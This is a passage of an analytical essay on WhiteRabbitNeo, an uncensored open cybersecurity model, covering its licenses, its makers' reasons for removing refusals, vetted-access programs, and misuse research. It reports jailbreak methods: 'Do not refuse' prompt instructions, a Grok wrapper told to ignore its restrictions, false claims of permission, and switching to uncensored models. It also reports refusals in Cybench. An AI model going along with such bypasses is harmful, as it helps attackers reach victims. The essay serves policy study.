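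Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, even where misuse was clear. Their main example is Stable Diffusion. People have used image generators like it to make sexual images of others without consent, which the terms would prohibit, but the makers have not sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue operators of websites that used open models to make such images, but under California law, not a model license.

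Companies have more control when they run the model themselves. OpenAI, for instance, banned a developer who built a chatbot imitating a presidential candidate. Kindo could likewise close an account on its web app.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid. They worry that private terms discourage honest research and restrict competition, though they regret that developers would have fewer tools against misuse. Newman and Sawicki's proposals in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) include voiding problematic terms and penalizing the cumulative use of unenforceable ones.

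Supporters of responsible AI licenses see them as combining openness with some control. DeepSeek's preamble says the restrictions exist so that the licensor can act against misuse. Chae and colleagues recognize most of the legal weaknesses, but they want better licenses that are designed for AI models and have the forbidden uses built in. Among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, they found that 61.4 percent had permissive licenses and only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy. By their standard, DeepSeek's license is better constructed than the V3 card's combination of Apache 2.0 and an extension.

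Better drafting would help most with companies that check licenses before they adopt a model, since many of them follow the terms without being sued. It would do much less to deter an anonymous attacker. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect misuse, even where their terms are enforceable.

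## Why the models were released uncensored, and how people responded

WhiteRabbitNeo's makers left out refusals so that security professionals could get answers about attacks, accepting that criminals could get them too. Their case for this was fairly strong in 2024, when commercial chatbots often refused such requests. It is weaker in 2026, because vetted professionals can now get wider access to much better models. Security experts mostly welcomed WhiteRabbitNeo, and apparently none of them discussed the license.

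### What "uncensored" meant

The model cards give reasons for the release but don't explain why the models lack refusals. Tissera explained this in September 2024 on David's Product Hunt page, after a user asked how the training differed from that of models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He said he had deliberately left out safety alignment, the training that teaches models to refuse, to serve people such as penetration testers, who had "traditionally been locked out" of the commercial models.

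Long defined "uncensored" more loosely on the same page, to mean that nobody had restricted the model in training. She acknowledged that the model might produce content some people would object to, and gave the example of a request for a script to hack an Amazon cloud service.

The instructions in WhiteRabbitNeo's sample prompts, such as "Do not refuse", suggest that the training may not have removed every refusal, since a model that never refused wouldn't need them. Tissera may have included them as a precaution, or the models may still have refused some requests because of their base models or training examples. A published refusal rate would have shown whether they did.

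### The makers' argument

Kindo made the case most fully in a later essay on AI censorship. The argument rests on three premises: defenders need to know how attacks work, commercial models refuse requests for that information, and serious attackers will find other tools anyway. If all three are true, refusals mainly hinder people who follow the rules.

The essay is more balanced than the marketing. Kindo grants that refusals can stop amateurs from producing malware or phishing emails, and that they give society time to adapt. It also accepts that an uncensored model will give harmful instructions to anyone who asks. As a remedy, it proposes educating users and having them accept "responsible use agreements", perhaps with some way to trace what the model produces.

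This remedy relies heavily on the license terms, but the extension has no malware clause and would be hard to enforce. Kindo doesn't mention it in the essay.

Kindo also writes that the benefits outweigh the risks "provided the users are the good actors", but no one can ensure that when anyone can download the model. In the same essay, Kindo says it would rather have criminals use a mainstream AI service, where some oversight is possible, than go "completely off-grid". That is a fair argument against heavily restricting mainstream services, but it is also an argument against publishing WhiteRabbitNeo, which criminals can run on their own machines without oversight.

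One of Kindo's proposals would avoid this problem by having AI services offer a "research mode" with fewer restrictions only to verified security researchers. The first two premises support this arrangement as much as an open release. Only the third, that attackers will have the tools anyway, favors giving the model to everyone instead.

### Attack knowledge and the Metasploit comparison

The first premise is the easiest to accept, because a list of possible weaknesses is of limited use until someone checks which ones an intruder could exploit, and that often means writing the attack. Manoske told SecurityWeek in October 2024 that the model "must be uncensored" to do this, even though that makes it equally useful to adversaries.

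Manoske said the makers thought of WhiteRabbitNeo as an open-source AI version of Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made attacks that many testers use. Kevin Townsend, who wrote the article, found the comparison apt. In his account, many people disliked Metasploit at first because criminals could use it. It later became clear that criminals could write their own exploits as fast or faster, while testers gained a quick way to check their own systems. Kindo's essay places uncensored models in the same tradition.

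The comparison works as a defense of public dual-use tools in general, but Metasploit's attacks are published code, so defenders can study them and teach their security products to recognize them. A language model writes new code for each request. Manoske's partial answer was that WhiteRabbitNeo is meant to produce exploits that are hard to disguise and therefore easy for security products to detect, since "Genuine pentesters don't need obfuscation." He gave no test results, and a user can always rework the code afterwards or retrain the model. Some genuine testers do need disguise, because a client may hire them to find out whether its staff would notice a careful intruder. The sample conversation on the 13B card also includes advice on avoiding detection.

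The other difference is that users can also learn from a model. Vann wrote that earlier versions had helped novices work through competition tasks step by step at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Such guidance benefits students and junior defenders, but novice criminals can get it too. Metasploit's history is therefore only a rough guide to the effects of a tool like WhiteRabbitNeo.

### Whether commercial models still refuse

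Independent evidence supports the lockout that Tissera described. *Cybench* (2024), which introduced the hacking benchmark later used to test V3, records refusals by two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one case, a model worked out a general plan and then declined to write the exploit. In others, it raised an ethical concern, noted that it was in a competition and carried on. Refusals were therefore an unpredictable obstacle even in a legitimate exercise. Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) also lists "restrictive safety guardrails from commercial providers" among the barriers to using AI in security work, though Cisco was releasing its own security model.

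By 2026 the large laboratories had begun to offer something close to Kindo's "research mode". In February 2026, OpenAI announced an identity-based pilot in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, with $10 million in credits for defensive work. In April it was expanding the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security tasks. In May, in *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI promised approved defenders fewer refusals when they look for weaknesses, analyze malware or take apart compiled programs.

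Even for approved users, OpenAI blocks credential theft, techniques for staying hidden, deploying malware and attacks on third parties' systems. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warns that some refusals remain and that approval doesn't guarantee access to every specialized model. Firms can't pass the access on to their customers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* explains that individual members can lose approval if they turn off the required account security or have no qualifying hardware key, a small device that proves who is logging in. *Trusted Access for Cyber* also limits the work to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, a rule the WhiteRabbitNeo extension doesn't have.

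Anthropic was stricter, giving only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for wide release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In June 2026, dk1891, the developer of a rival hacking model, complained in the Hacker News post *Show HN* that public models still refuse offensive tasks and that the specialized ones are "gated for enterprises", which leaves out smaller firms. The post is an advertisement, and dk1891 overlooks that OpenAI also verifies individuals.

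Widely available models have become useful as well. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* describes how Hadrian, a Dutch security company, used them to find hundreds of issues in open-source software within hours. Tissera's reason for leaving out refusals therefore no longer holds for most professionals who are willing to identify themselves. It still partly applies to testers who fail the vetting or whose work falls outside the permitted tasks.

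Confidentiality is a separate reason to prefer a downloaded model. Vann recommended V3 for networks cut off from the internet, and a tester may have promised a client that no data will leave the building. OpenAI's program doesn't exempt members from data storage by default. But confidentiality doesn't by itself require a model without refusals.

### Whether attackers would have the tools anyway

Kindo cites FraudGPT and WormGPT, chatbots advertised on criminal markets, as tools that criminals already have. They are poor examples of independent criminal models. *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* (2025), from Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, describes its researchers' attempt to get access to FraudGPT. The seller gave them a login that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency to fix it. The researchers concluded that he had no working product and was cheating his customers.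 Some tools sold under the WormGPT name did work, but they relied on mainstream models. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one that was apparently xAI's Grok with instructions to ignore its restrictions.

The premise has held up better than the examples. In August 2026, Cisco's researchers published an analysis of chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed. Hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed commercial models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). When a model refused a request, they often got around the refusal by claiming to have permission. Attackers had access to better models than WhiteRabbitNeo, so it is hard to argue that its release gave them much by then.

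However, the researchers probably undercounted people who run downloaded models in other programs, because the logs came from machines running tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which connect to commercial models. Those other programs leave different traces, or none.

The same analysis shows that refusals can still slow an attacker down. Cisco Talos describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who spent a long time trying to persuade one model to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one instance, the resulting operation copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The researchers don't name the uncensored model, so the case isn't evidence against WhiteRabbitNeo, but it shows that a freely available uncensored model can help a criminal.

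The third premise is also partly circular. Attackers can get uncensored models because developers publish them, and each developer can cite the others as justification. The argument is reasonable when many such models are already available, since withholding one more changes little. It was less convincing in December 2023, when, according to Vann, WhiteRabbitNeo was the first model of its kind.

### What the extra training added

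Kassianik and colleagues tested WhiteRabbitNeo's second generation while evaluating Cisco's own model, Foundation-Sec-8B. They compared the 8B and 70B versions with the Llama 3.1 models of the same sizes. Three of the four tests use multiple-choice questions about security. In the fourth, CTIBench-RCM, the model reads a description of a flaw and names the underlying type of weakness. Each score is the average share of correct answers over ten runs.

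| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | WhiteRabbitNeo V2 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | WhiteRabbitNeo V2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-MCQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.678 | 0.680 |
| CTIBench-RCM | 0.630 | 0.631 | 0.709 | 0.711 |
| CyberMetric-500 | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| SecBench | 0.735 | 0.738 | 0.832 | 0.836 |

WhiteRabbitNeo's scores are almost the same as Llama's, and every difference is smaller than the variation between runs. At least one of the tests can detect the effect of more training, since Foundation-Sec-8B, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.720 on CTIBench-RCM after further training on about five billion tokens (pieces of text) of security material.

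These tests don't measure refusals or attack skill, so WhiteRabbitNeo could still be better than Llama at writing exploits. But they suggest that most of WhiteRabbitNeo's security knowledge came from Meta. If so, Tissera mainly made the model refuse less, and refusals account for even more of the difference between the two models than Kindo's marketing implies. The best available figure for attack skill comes from Kindo, which reported that V3 solved 5 percent of Cybench tasks.

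### Reactions

Comments on Product Hunt were almost all enthusiastic, which is normal on a page where developers promote a launch. Larry Osakwe was pleased to have "No more LLMs telling you they can't ethically do something." Shuai Guan tried the model and preferred it to Cursor and Copilot, two general programming assistants. The only criticism was that new users might find the jargon difficult.

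Some of the praise was not independent. In a second group of comments on David's page, Bryan Vann, who later announced V3 for Kindo, called WhiteRabbitNeo the only model he had seen that would write penetration testing code for him. Another commenter repeated much of Long's introduction, including her misspelling of Tissera's name.

The three experts whom SecurityWeek asked were positive too, but two had reservations. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo called the new version an important asset for simulating attackers. Amit Zimerman of Oasis Security welcomed its offensive uses but warned that it could fall into the wrong hands, and urged organizations to adopt "strict governance and ethical guidelines". Mayuresh Dani of Qualys was impressed by the Llama 3 models and liked that the series was open source, but cautioned that users should check everything the models produce. All three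 work for security companies, and none reported testing the new version. Townsend himself expected security leaders to accept it quickly.

Zimerman came closest to discussing the license when he asked organizations that use the models to write rules, but he didn't comment on the makers' own. Neither the other experts nor the Product Hunt commenters mentioned the forbidden uses. In an unrelated discussion on the Hugging Face page for the 13B model, *developed by OpenAI?*, AkalankaUS asked what the phrase in the title meant, and Tissera answered that it came from the base model. There seems to have been no public debate about whether the restrictions suited a hacking model, or even about their existence.

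### Evidence of misuse

No public report seems to connect WhiteRabbitNeo to a specific attack. Cisco Talos called it "popular among cybercriminals" in 2025, but gave no figures and described no crime. Talos based the claim on a sample of the model's output and the observation that the model will readily write attack tools and phishing emails. In the same article, Talos wrote that many criminals preferred commercial models because uncensored ones run on the user's own machine and the better ones need expensive hardware.

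The broadest study of such models is *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025). They collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face and linked each one to the models and datasets it came from. They trained a classifier on known examples to predict which of the others were uncensored, and it identified 11,598. About three quarters of these are compressed copies of other models. The count also includes ordinary base models, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which were never trained to refuse. The number of models that someone deliberately made uncensored is therefore much smaller.

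To check the result, Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful questions to a sample of 84 uncensored and 22 censored models. On average, the uncensored models answered 69 percent of the questions and the censored models answered 23 percent. For questions about malware, the figures were 89 and 30 percent.

Lin and colleagues describe WhiteRabbitNeo as a maker of models for offensive security and the operator of a web app. They also searched three underground forums and found 32 posts about uncensored models, some of which mentioned whiterabbitneo.com. One forum thread they cite is titled "WhiteRabbitNeo | AI-Powered Cybersecurity Helper ChatGPT-Style". These mentions show that people on the forums knew of the site and perhaps recommended it, but not that anyone used it in an attack.

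Lin and colleagues nevertheless count whiterabbitneo.com among their "malicious services", a term they define as the misuse of uncensored models for cybercrime. This conflicts with Kindo's description of the product as a tool for authorized testing. The study classified web apps by what they offered and treated help with hacking as malicious in itself, without evidence about who used WhiteRabbitNeo's app or whether those people had permission. The label is still understandable, since the app's home page displayed sample questions about carrying out attacks. Kindo's account is no better documented, because it rests on the makers' description of their intended customers.

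Lin and colleagues also think that uploading uncensored models breaks Hugging Face's content policy. They found that Hugging Face relies on users to report such models and had marked only 17 percent of those in the study as not suitable for all audiences.

They checked the models' licenses, which is rare in research on uncensored models. They identified 98 uncensored open models behind 52 web apps and concluded that 25 were in commercial use against their licenses. But they looked only at whether each license allows commercial use. They put the DeepSeek license under "No restriction", despite its list of forbidden uses, and Meta's licenses under "Limited restriction". The 25 violations therefore don't include models under either company's license, and they didn't test whether anyone had broken the rules on WhiteRabbitNeo's cards.
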